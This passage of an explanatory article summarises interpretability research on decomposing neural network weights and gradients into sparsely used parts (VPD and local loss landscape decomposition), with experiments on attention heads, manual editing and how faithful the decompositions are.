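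Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Suppose that 10,000 inactive parts each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their sum is typically about 1 in size, but an adversary that removes all the negative contributions can raise it to about 50. Parts that are harmless in ordinary use can therefore fail a worst-case test. To limit this effect, the researchers made the adversary use the same choices on all 128 texts in a batch, so it couldn't tune them to the noise in a single text. The large divergences occurred despite this restriction, and the team expects that better decompositions could be much more robust.

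A bracket-matching example shows why the stricter test is still useful. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Some of the subcomponents identified as necessary for this prediction write the output of attention in layer 1. Removing them from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015. In a reduced model that kept only the important subcomponents, the probability stayed at about 1 after the same removal, which would suggest that this attention layer was unnecessary. When the other subcomponents were masked adversarially, it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result.

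### Computations that span several heads

A single computation in a transformer can be spread across several attention heads, even though heads are natural units in the design. In layer 1, every query and key subcomponent had some weight in several heads.

A subcomponent's weight in several heads could be incidental, so Bushnaq and colleagues examined what particular subcomponents do. An attention score depends on a query and a key, so VPD splits it into a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents. One pair, whose subcomponents are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, directs attention to the preceding few tokens. This behaviour is strongest in one head, which researchers would normally label a "previous token head", but removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been substantial.

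This is good evidence that one computation is distributed across heads. It also means that disabling the most obvious head would remove only part of the behaviour and might disrupt other computations that pass through that head.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, so a researcher can change its effect directly. The team chose a subcomponent in the layer 2 MLP that is active on the first character of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with one that favours the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

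The edit worked but had some side effects. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned low-rank adapters for the same matrix to predict "o" while preserving the model's other predictions. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on ordinary text throughout the dataset.

Adapters trained on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons than the manual edit, but more elsewhere. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit in both places. Manual editing may therefore be most useful when examples are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Behaviour more entangled with other abilities would be a harder test.

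### Interactions between the remaining parts

Knowing which subcomponents an input needs does not explain how they work together. In the bracket example, removing one important MLP subcomponent lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, and removing another lowered it to 0.243. Removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate removals raised the loss by 1.24 and 0.81, while the joint removal raised it by 2.48. The joint increase exceeds the sum of the separate ones by about 0.42, so the subcomponents interact even in this small example.

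MLP neurons are a major source of such interactions, because each applies a nonlinear function to the combined contributions of many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how often two subcomponents make large contributions to the same neurons on the same tokens. Most pairs overlapped little, and many of the large overlaps were between subcomponents that a clustering method had already grouped together, or involved a few subcomponents that were active almost everywhere. Layer 1 had many more large overlaps, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the decomposition went wrong there.

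They call this measure crude, and it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the model's output. They also suggest that interactions are likely to be sparse, because unrelated computations would interfere with each other if they interacted strongly. Training may therefore keep unrelated computations apart, but this gives little reason to expect sparse interactions between computations that have to work together.

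### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman and colleagues' method, local loss landscape decomposition, splits up gradients instead of weights. For each input, they compare the network's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, and calculate the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights. The method then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient.

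They first tested the method on toy networks with known parts. In a network that computed linear combinations of ten inputs, the method found one direction for each input and reconstructed the gradients with an error of 6.4%. In a nonlinear network that squared five inputs, it also found one direction per input, but the error was 32%.

Moving the squaring network's weights along each direction mainly changed the output for the relevant input, and moving them along several directions at once produced mostly independent effects. Large movements began to affect other outputs, but much less strongly. This is direct evidence that some directions are nearly separable over a finite distance, although only in a toy network.

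The results on larger networks were preliminary. The reconstruction error was 40% for one attention block of an eight-million-parameter language model and 23% for one block of an image classifier. Many of the language model's directions corresponded to recognisable patterns, such as common phrases or the names of characters in a story.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on gradients at the trained weights. For the redundant function a + b − ab at a = b = 1, the gradient is zero, so the method would detect neither part. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local gradients work well partly because large networks have more parameters than they need, and warn that this could change with other training methods. VPD is better suited to finding redundancy because it tests large removals. But the gradient method's directions can also describe changes that fine-tuning might make, even if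 those changes don't remove anything.

### Whether the parts were there to be found

VPD's training objective favours small sets of removable parts, so it might impose separability on a network instead of finding separability that is already there. Bushnaq and colleagues say they assume that networks do not use all their mechanisms on every input. They also acknowledge that rank-one matrices and the frequency penalty are only proxies for computational simplicity, and that better ones may exist.

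They reply in part that VPD can only rearrange the network's existing weights. Every masked model has the original architecture, and the subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to the original matrices. Transcoders, a common alternative, replace each MLP with a wider layer trained to imitate it, and this wider layer can learn computations the original could not perform.

That restriction alone would still allow a separate component for every training input, each giving the right output when all the others are absent. Those components would form a lookup table and explain nothing about the network. The output must also stay correct whichever combination of the other components is removed. This requirement is meant to exclude lookup tables, because leaving some of their components switched on would ruin the output.

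Two experiments support the reply. In the first, the researchers made eight times as many subcomponents available, but the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). Transcoders used more features whenever more were available. In the second, the researchers trained transcoders to preserve the model's final output. Some raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested as they had been trained, but by about 3 when each layer's input contained the errors of earlier replacements. The transcoders had come to depend on their training conditions. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 under all the conditions tested.

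Many individual subcomponents clearly depend on the run. The researchers decomposed the same model with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in the other run. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, but only 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. Untrained decompositions scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer's activity, scored 0.61 or 0.81, depending on the design.

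Bushnaq and colleagues respond that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. That is plausible, but it brings back the original problem, because a pattern in the subcomponents may also reflect an arbitrary choice of decomposition. A role that recurs across several runs, such as directing attention to recent tokens, would be safer to interpret than the exact weights of one subcomponent.

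The reconstruction errors are also evidence of whether a network can be separated into sparsely used parts. If it cannot, VPD should either need to keep many subcomponents or have a high loss. The language model's results are mixed, since it performs well under random removals but fails severely under adversarial ones. One control would be to run VPD on networks built to have no separable parts and check whether the results clearly show a failure.

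For practical work, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the removals a researcher intends to make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology could remove the relevant subcomponents and check the model on unrelated text. This test doesn't require the decomposition to be unique or robust to every possible combination of removals.
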